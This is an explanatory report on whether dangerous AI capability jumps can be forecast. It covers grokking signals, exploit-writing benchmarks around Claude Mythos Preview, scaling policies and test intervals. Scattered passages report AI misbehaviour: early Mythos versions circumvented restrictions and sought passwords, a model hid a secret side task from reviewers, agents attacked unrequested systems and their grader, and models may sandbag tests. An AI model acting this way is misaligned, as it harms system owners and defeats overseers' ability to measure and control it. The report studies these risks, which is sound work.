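An alarm that didn't require knowing the mechanism would be much more useful, because it might warn of skills nobody has named. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) proposes one based on the order of training examples. At a given checkpoint, the method updates the network on one batch and then another, repeats this in the opposite order, and measures how far apart the two results are. A large difference means the loss has become sensitive to the path training takes.

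In a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, this signal rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. The warning often came long before the skill. In the slowest run, the warning came at step 3,000 and the skill appeared at step 115,000.

Such an early alarm is hard to use because the time between it and grokking can vary widely. In two runs with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 1,500, but one run grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu reports a very close mathematical relationship between the lead time, which is the number of steps from alarm to grokking, and the step at which grokking happens. But if alarms nearly always come in the first few thousand steps, the lead time makes up most of the steps before any late grokking, so the two numbers will be closely related almost automatically. The relationship also can't be used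 to predict when grokking will happen, because calculating the lead time requires already knowing that.

False alarms are another concern. Xu's alarm requires only tenfold growth in the signal and a minimum level, but in earlier arithmetic experiments the signal grew 30- to 50-fold even in runs that never grokked. The signal seems connected to learning, since suppressing the related part of the updates delayed or prevented grokking in all three kinds of task. However, the networks had at most 1.5 million parameters.

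The local learning coefficient, another general measure, describes roughly how precisely a network's parameters have to be set to keep its loss low. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked it through the training of a 3-million-parameter language model and used its plateaus to divide training into five stages. The model learned common pairs of tokens first and longer phrases next. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. The researchers identified these stages after training had finished, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has yet shown that the coefficient can predict a change before it happens.

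Researchers can calculate a refined version of the coefficient for a single attention head. The survey reports that this version led researchers to a mechanism they hadn't known about, which recognises common groups of tokens even when the tokens aren't adjacent. This is closer to what a developer needs for skills nobody has named, but the refined coefficient takes a lot of computation and has worked only in toy models.

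Howe describes work by Hennick and Corlouer that found spectral signals, which summarise the overall structure of a network's internal activity, before sudden changes in four settings. The work gave no lead time or false-alarm rate. One of Howe's own spectral monitors shows why those numbers matter. In its first tests, it warned of the skill 34,200 steps ahead, but it then raised false alarms on new runs. It had mostly been detecting the changes Howe made to the training, not the approach of the skill.

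### How far this is from a frontier model

Howe trained all the models on a single consumer graphics card and studied one harmless skill, whose precursor researchers already knew. Most capabilities that worry people have no known precursor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions two other skills with internal precursors, grammar and the recall of facts, but researchers found nearly all such evidence in hindsight. Researchers can forecast a skill by fine-tuning without knowing its mechanism, but they still need examples of the skill.

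Knowing the mechanism behind a skill at one point in training may not be enough either. The survey describes cases where a skill stays the same while the attention heads responsible for it change, and others where induction heads later become a different kind of head. A monitor that tracks one head could stop working while the model was still improving.

Induction heads are also an unusually easy case because they form so early. Pythia models learn to continue repetitions within the first 1% of pretraining (by about step 1,000 of 143,000). Exploit-writing probably depends on many things a model learns much later, some of them in post-training, which these experiments don't cover. The closest result in the survey concerns an unwanted behaviour, cheating for reward, during training on human ratings. Signals such as changes in the variety of a model's outputs predicted later cheating with a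 score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Developers can test for false alarms using moderately sized models blocked from learning a skill. According to the survey, 6.9-billion-parameter models trained without text related to biological hazards did not acquire the targeted knowledge. Exploit-writing looks harder to block. Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved most exploit tasks after Moonshot cut material from its training data, so it could not serve as an example of a model without the skill.

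In a more realistic next experiment, researchers could train a 400-million-parameter model with ten different seeds, save checkpoints every 50 steps around the expected jump, and try to forecast grammar or factual recall, since both already have candidate precursors. They could then add a post-training task that rewards the precursor but not the skill, and test whether the precursor still predicts the skill.

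## Did testing catch a real jump before release? Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026 Anthropic was in roughly the same position as the bug-fixing company. Each new Claude model was better than the last at writing code, reasoning, working alone, and finding and repairing faults in software. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos Preview, which could also attack software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who tested the model for Anthropic, say the company did not explicitly train it to do so. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* describes the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The improvements that made the model better at patching weaknesses also made it better at exploiting them.

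Outsiders can't check this against the training data, and ordinary coding data may contain a lot of security material, as Moonshot's may have. Still, this is the best-documented example of a dangerous skill developing from related harmless skills in a leading model.

### From early signs to a limited release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early results in training suggested its general capabilities would be very strong. With earlier models, Anthropic had let its staff use a new checkpoint once tests run during training looked satisfactory. This time it first kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. The team found no reason to stop, and staff began using the model widely on 24 February. The previous top model, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out 19 days earlier.

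Most of the work that revealed how strong the model's cyber skills were seems to have come after that date. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues reported what they had found over the previous month. When a user told it to, the model could find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

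Anthropic announced the model that day, six weeks after internal use began. Under the name Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to selected partners that maintain important software, for defensive work.

### How large the jump was

The simplest comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview uses Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found weaknesses in the browser, which its maker Mozilla then fixed. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn them into working exploits against the old version, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. The system card lists 250 trials for this test, which would put Mythos Preview's success rate at 72%. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so the exploits were not complete attacks on a real user.

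The difference between 181 successes and 2 mostly reflects reliability. Nearly all the successful runs used the same two bugs, whichever bug the model had started from. Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct bugs, and Opus 4.6 could exploit one. That is still a large improvement, but a developer counting distinct bugs would have seen a much smaller jump than one counting successes.

Anthropic then removed the two most-used bugs, and the score of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went up. After reading a few transcripts, the testers suspected that Sonnet 4.6 could already tell which bugs were the most promising but couldn't turn them into exploits, so it wasted effort on them. If they are right, a model that mostly failed the test already had part of the skill.

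Older benchmarks were little help because the model had reached the top of them. It succeeded in all ten attempts at each of 35 Cybench hacking challenges. On CyberGym, where a model has to trigger known weaknesses, it scored 83%, up from 67% for Opus 4.6. That 16-point gain looks fairly ordinary, and CyberGym doesn't require a working exploit.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that when Mythos Preview came out, no public benchmark for exploits was hard enough to measure it. Two such benchmarks came out in May. One of them, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), collected 898 real weaknesses and gave each model two hours to exploit each one, with standard defences switched off.

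| Model | Exploits that worked | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |

Within Anthropic, the score rose tenfold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Across the industry the jump was smaller, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was also available by April, was already at 54. A regulator with results from both companies would have been less surprised than one who followed only Claude models. (Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview but is a less capable model. It gave up after 14 minutes on average, against 67 for Opus 4.6, so its score may reflect how soon it stopped more than what it could do.)

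Not every measure shows a break. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on weaknesses in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money, and added up how much each model could steal in a simulation. The total for Anthropic's models doubled every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months from Opus 4.5 onwards. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model, which is less than one doubling. The test had only 12 contracts, so a single valuable one can change the total a lot. Still, anyone following this measure would have expected something like Mythos Preview.

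### Would a ladder have given warning?

The other new benchmark, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), grades partial progress by splitting exploitation into 16 abilities, arranged in five ascending tiers. It used 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs web-page programs in Chrome, with V8's usual defences switched on. A program checked each ability, and each model had three attempts per bug. The table gives the number of bugs on which each model reached each stage.

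| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the bug | Some control inside the protected area | Control outside it | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

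A pass-or-fail test would report only the last column, where every model but one scores zero. The ladder separates a model that can barely trigger a bug from one that has got halfway to an attack. The jump also looks smaller when measured by the average number of abilities shown per attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Mythos 5 reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.9 of the 16 abilities, compared with 4.4 for GPT-5.5. That is a little over twice as many, whereas the last column shows 18 against 0.

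If ExploitBench had existed a year earlier, it would have first shown progress on the middle rung with Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues report that no earlier Claude model made any progress inside the protected area. Opus 4.6 was released 19 days before the internal use of Mythos Preview began, so a regulator who tested public models would have had 19 days of warning. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 before its release, so its own warning could have been somewhat longer.

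Results on the middle rung also do little to predict when a model will reach the next one. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the middle rung on more bugs than any other public model but never got further, while GPT-5.5 reached it on fewer bugs and did get further. An alarm set at that rung would have gone off for every model in the table except Haiku 4.5, but only Mythos Preview went on to run its own code. A proper count of false alarms would require following each model's checkpoints or its successors, and the table covers only finished models.

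Setting the alarm one rung higher would make it more specific, since only GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview got that far. GPT-5.5 later completed one exploit when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding software. But the alarm would come very late. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 21 bugs where it got outside the protected area, so by the time a model reaches that rung reliably, it may already have the whole skill. Howe's small models had the same problem, because the early signal caused false alarms and needed a later signal to confirm it.

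Anthropic did have a ladder of its own. It regularly ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause at each one, from tier 1 to tier 5, the most severe. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 caused many crashes at the two lowest tiers but only one each at tier 3. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs. The ladder could detect the new skill as soon as someone ran it on a Mythos checkpoint, but the earlier models' results gave hardly any hint that the next model would reach tier 5.

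So a ladder would probably have helped Anthropic most during training. Tests on successive checkpoints could have shown the model moving past the middle rungs while there was still time to change the plan. Anthropic tests several checkpoints of each model and looks at trends across them, but it has not published checkpoint-by-checkpoint results for exploits.

### A bend in Anthropic's index

Anthropic also looked for a jump in general ability. It used the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Both indices use item response theory, a method from educational testing that places students and exam questions on one scale. Here the students are models and the questions are benchmarks. In its usual form,

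expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Models don't all need to take the same tests, which is very convenient when benchmarks keep going out of date. Anthropic's fit covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

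The formula also shows why easy benchmarks are a problem. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.2, models with capabilities of 140 and 145 would score 50% and 73%, a clear difference. Models at 160 and 165 would score 98.2% and 99.3%, and a few badly written questions could hide that gap. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview in this way, so its position on the scale was uncertain.

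To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted its best models by date, split the record at an earlier model and fitted a straight line to each part:

slope ratio = late slope / early slope

A ratio of 1 means progress continued at the old pace. Anthropic tried three places to split the record and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the split at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the split at Opus 4.6.

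The range is so wide because the late part is very short. Suppose the early slope is 10 points a year, and the newest model scores 5 points higher than the last one after 0.2 years. The late slope is then 25 points a year, and the ratio is 2.5. If the new model had scored 3 points lower, the late slope would be 10 and the ratio would be 1, which means no acceleration. An error of that size is quite possible. When Anthropic later refitted the index, the best Mythos Preview checkpoint scored 158.9, with a 95% interval that went down to 156.2.

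The ratio depends on the announcement date as well as the score. If the company in this example had announced the same model 0.2 years later, the ratio would have been 1.25. A company's launch schedule can therefore create or remove a bend in the trend without any change in the model.

Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio held up. It also refitted the index as of each past release to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. It still names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. A regulator could reasonably treat a ratio like this as a reason to investigate, but not as a measurement of how much faster progress has become.

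### Did the bend last?

Later models are a better test of a lasting acceleration than the ratio, because such an acceleration would have carried them further and further above the old trend. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of about 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, was only 1.0 point above the trend, within the normal range.

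Mythos 5, released on 9 June, was the next model to advance Anthropic's best score. It came nine weeks after Mythos Preview, so each possible pace of progress predicts a different gain:

| Pace after Mythos Preview | Expected gain by Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Old trend, 13.6 points a year | 2.3 points |
| Late slope with the split at Opus 4.5, 28.8 a year | 5.0 points |
| Late slope with the split at Opus 4.6, 67.4 a year | 11.6 points |

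Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a gain of 2.4 points. Anthropic concludes that the trend shifted upwards once and then continued at its old rate. The estimate matches the old trend almost perfectly, but this is partly luck, because the interval around each score is several points wide. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the data are strong evidence against a rate of 67.4 points a year but can't rule out 28.8.

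Claude Opus 5 then scored 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3, which Anthropic considers indistinguishable from Mythos 5's score. It was the first model in the cheaper Opus line to score above the old trend. Anthropic calls the picture inconclusive and doesn't read it as a further acceleration. By then, scores that had been a jump for one restricted model were becoming normal for Anthropic's newer models.

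A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have correctly predicted the pace of progress after Mythos Preview, but would have been off by about five months on when its level of capability would arrive. Anthropic attributes the shift to particular advances by its human researchers and has kept the details secret. Those researchers could perhaps have predicted a jump, but nobody could have predicted it from public scores.

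### What outside testers found

Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. On Anthropic's general index, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. The two indices use different data and trends, but Mythos Preview's similar leads on them fit the claim that most of its cyber skill came from a general improvement.

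Epoch AI made this estimate in June. Much of the jump appeared on benchmarks such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which didn't exist in April. Some people had earlier argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which was nearly true on the tests they used because both models scored close to the maximum. Some testers had also used an early checkpoint that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version on 7 April. At least part of the jump therefore happened between two checkpoints of the same model, where Anthropic could have observed it.

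Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better at finding weaknesses. Reports of serious weaknesses at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness in curl and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE also claims that some small open models can recognise several of the bugs Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview.

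The bug-fixing company's models would have been good at security review for some time, and those scores might have been levelling off just before exploit-writing improved. In March, Anthropic's researchers had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them. This was correct, but some of their colleagues were already using Mythos Preview by then. Models had become good at finding and fixing weaknesses well before they became good at exploiting them, and the gap closed within a single release.

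Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been measuring the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80% reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI doesn't know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and it can't measure them precisely. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without a limit on how much text they could process per task, the models almost never failed, so AISI had to impose one to get usable estimates.

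AISI also had a test that could measure partial progress before Mythos Preview was released. It simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6's results did give some warning, since a model that gets halfway on average has plainly begun to acquire the skill. However, the simulation had no active defenders, so finishing it doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company.

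In April the model could not complete AISI's second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer checkpoint and reported in May that it had completed the industrial attack in three of ten attempts and the company attack in six of ten. The company attack's rise from three successes to six could easily be chance with only ten attempts. The industrial result is harder to dismiss, because no model had completed that simulation before.

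Epoch AI identifies the newer checkpoint as the version that partners received on 7 April. If so, the model the institute tested before release was weaker than the one Anthropic released. The system card cited an early checkpoint's failure on an industrial simulation, apparently the same simulation, as a limit on how much the model had improved, but that limit was out of date on the day Anthropic published it.

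### What people knew, and when

Nobody seems to have forecast this skill. The early signs Anthropic describes were of general capability, not exploits. Broader forecasts tended to be too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected leading models to solve 55% to 66% of Cybench by January 2026, and in April Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic gave it. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic used 35 of the 40 challenges and the forecast was for three months earlier, but the gap is large. Forecasters could allow for such misses by expecting every skill sooner, but they still wouldn't know which one was about to jump.

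Anthropic detected that the model was unusually capable before internal use began, and responded with the 24-hour review. The reviewers mostly checked whether the model would act against the company, for example by trying to steal its own parameters. They also found that it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without being caught. Anthropic describes the review as a coarse check on the most acute risks.

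The review missed a problem that soon appeared in use. Early versions sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task, such as getting around restrictions or searching for passwords they weren't supposed to have. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal deployment, and admits that it didn't know the level of risk when it first deployed these versions. It had seen loosely similar behaviour during training, but its automated tests were poor at imitating long sessions on computers connected to a network. These incidents concern the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. Mythos Preview was better behaved than Opus 4.6 by most of Anthropic's measures, but its greater skill made the same recklessness more dangerous.

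Anthropic detected the exploit skill before general release, which is the clearest success in the case. Its staff spent weeks using the model on real software because the standard tests could no longer measure what it could do. They found a dangerous ability that nobody had trained for, so the company kept the model from the public, although its own release rules did not require this.

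## Does a warning arrive in time for anyone to act on it?

Suppose the bug-fixing company's tests show that its model is learning to write exploits. That warning helps only if the company acts on it and can have safeguards ready before anyone, including its own engineers, uses the model.

### What the companies have promised

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July and sets four thresholds. Two cover help with making chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems with enough access and responsibility to commit serious sabotage, and one covers AI that could automate research or dramatically speed it up. None covers hacking, so the bug-fixing company could adopt the whole policy and still have no rule for exploit-writing.

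The policy sets deadlines for reports. Anthropic commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model used only inside the company, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic concludes that the model poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones.

Anthropic has also changed what happens at a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't promise to do alone. For instance, once AI is automating research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs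 for threats. It recommends, but doesn't promise, protection strong enough to stop hackers backed by the most capable states. It does promise to delay development if it has passed or is about to pass the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops and the others don't, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. That is a fair argument, but it makes the response to a warning depend on what competitors are doing at the time. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

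OpenAI tracks hacking under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two capability levels for each kind of danger. It defines High capability as able to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as able to open unprecedented new ones. According to The Decoder, a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its response to the Critical level, and that the framework gives no details of the tests.

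A company also needs a margin so that it starts preparing before its model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's early policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, because its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities grew fairly smoothly with scale, which is the assumption behind the visible-growth view. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could treat its existing safeguards as adequate if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In version 3.4, it says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one.

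These are voluntary policies, though GovAI notes that they served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### How far a model can move between tests

If a measure of ability doubles at a steady rate, then

growth between tests = 2^(time between tests / doubling time)

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. It is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. METR (2026) found that the leading models' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and that recent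 models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person a working week.

The table shows how many times longer the time horizon could become between one test and the next. The middle column uses a round figure of four months.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
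| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

A company that tested every six months under the old trend could miss a rise of about 80% between tests. It would now have to test every three months to avoid missing a larger rise.

Frequent testing isn't enough if the company needs time to respond. To be ready when the model reaches a dangerous level, it has to raise the alarm at

alarm level = dangerous level / 2^((time between tests + time to respond) / doubling time)

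Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and that safeguards take three months to build. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the company tests every six months, it has to start work when the model reaches 7 hours. With monthly tests, it can wait until about 18 hours. Even with continuous testing, it would have to start at 22 hours, because the model keeps improving while the company builds the safeguards. Past a certain point, the company gains more by preparing faster than by testing more often.

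An alarm at 7 hours will go off for many models that are far from dangerous. Managers may find it hard to justify three months of expensive work when a model still can't do any of the things they fear.

Companies don't simply test every month because thorough tests take time. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush their attempts to draw out the model's full ability. But with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the longer interval means that ability can grow by a further factor of 1.8 undetected between tests. The slower schedule is therefore better only if a rushed test would miss more than about 44% of the model's ability.

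### A good estimate of speed and a poor one of position

The growth rate is the more reliable part of this calculation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

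A threshold alarm needs an accurate estimate of a model's time horizon, but METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in its January set, and estimated the rest. The upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older set of tasks. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate this uncertainty alone could make a forecast of when a model will reach 40 hours more than four months early or late.

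New models also raise capability in steps. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that METR put Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. That is a 2.4-fold rise, whereas a 3.6-month doubling time predicts a 1.6-fold rise. The intervals are wide, so some of the excess may be measurement error. The author's median forecast for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. If Faisal's working week means 40 hours, the leading models had reached that level by November.

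Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures greatly exaggerate what models do in practice. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. This is good evidence that a company can't infer a model's usefulness as a researcher from METR's chart. It is less reassuring about exploits, because a computer can check whether an exploit works and an attacker can retry, which makes an attacker's task more like a benchmark than a messy research project.

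An outsider who relies on METR's public measurements may get no advance warning. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its capacity is limited, so it may measure a model only some time after release or not at all.

### Why a model can be more able than its score

The calculation so far assumes that a test shows everything the model can do. Any shortfall shortens the lead time. If a test shows only half of a model's true time horizon, its result is already 3.6 months out of date when the testers record it.

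Testers sometimes underestimate a model because they don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it make several attempts and counting the best. A model that writes a working exploit one time in ten scores 10% on a single attempt, but about 65% if the best of ten independent attempts counts. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps.

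Other gains come after the test, because users may build better tools for the released model, like those that nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at fixing software, or let it compute for longer on each problem. The developer can respond by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it has published the parameters. The margin before release should therefore cover these later gains, whose size the developer has to guess.

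A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as a danger for which it is still developing tests. Recognising a test lowers a model's score only if the model also holds back.

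If a model deliberately holds back on tests, no correction factor will help. Testers can estimate how much of a skill weak prompting hides by trying harder on a few examples, but a model that fails on purpose could hide the whole skill. It might do this best for the skills its developers fear most. Training a copy of the model on working exploits might make hiding the skill harder, since the training rewards success.

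### When the model is already at work inside the company

If a model can do harm before its release, a warning has to arrive earlier than the release date. One danger Anthropic describes in its policy is that AI systems used heavily inside an AI company could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. Mythos Preview had been in wide internal use for six weeks when Anthropic announced it. The company's August report describes a review process that comes before internal deployment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

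Even that may be too late for hacking. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

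OpenAI responded by pausing work on its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could restart. If the bug-fixing company tests exploit-writing on a machine connected to the internet, the test could cause the harm it was meant to warn about. The company therefore needs secure test machines before it knows whether the model is dangerous.

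Internal use can also shorten the lead time for every later warning. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The 3.6-month doubling time may already include much of that effect. If it halved again, to 1.8 months, a company that tested every six months could miss a tenfold rise between tests.

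### Two warnings that companies acted on

OpenAI got a warning in August 2026, when a few days of tests on Astra, a model it had not yet released, led it to conclude that it couldn't rule out the Critical level of hacking ability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, 7 August. A model is at the Critical level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

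OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra could do either. It paused internal work with the model unless that work met stricter security rules, and it began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. "Cannot rule out" is a useful trigger because it leads developers to act while they are still uncertain, though it also causes some false alarms.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra's workloads had yet to be moved to more secure systems. Under the company's new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing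 as the work being monitored.

This is about the best response to a test result on record. OpenAI found the ability during development and slowed down while it still could. But the test detected whatever ability Astra already had, rather than giving advance warning of it. The case also shows that preparing takes longer than stopping. Staff can stop a run within an hour, but OpenAI took more than eleven days to move the work to safe systems. ExploitBench might have given 19 days' warning of Mythos Preview's skill, which would have been enough time to call a halt but probably not enough to build new defences.

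Anthropic's warning was about the speed of research. Its policy counts the automated-research threshold as met if the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, and if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the change. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if computing and better methods together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, they would bring an 81-fold gain in a doubled year.

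*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) uses Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing to trace how the company judged whether it had crossed an acceleration threshold. In August, the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from its figures and considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned against it. On 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, but said this was uncertain.

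Nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up around Mythos Preview differed by more than a factor of two. A rule that required a clear measurement would have delayed action until after several more models, each of which would have helped build the next.

Allowing the company to act on its forecasts solves that problem, but outsiders can't check the forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from discussing the company's forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't give a date or name the models concerned. A regulator would have to trust the forecast or get access to the evidence behind it.

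### Slowing down on purpose

By late 2026, some company leaders wanted to slow AI development to allow time for safeguards. In his September essay, Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks by studying them. He thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make the models safer. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries then coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

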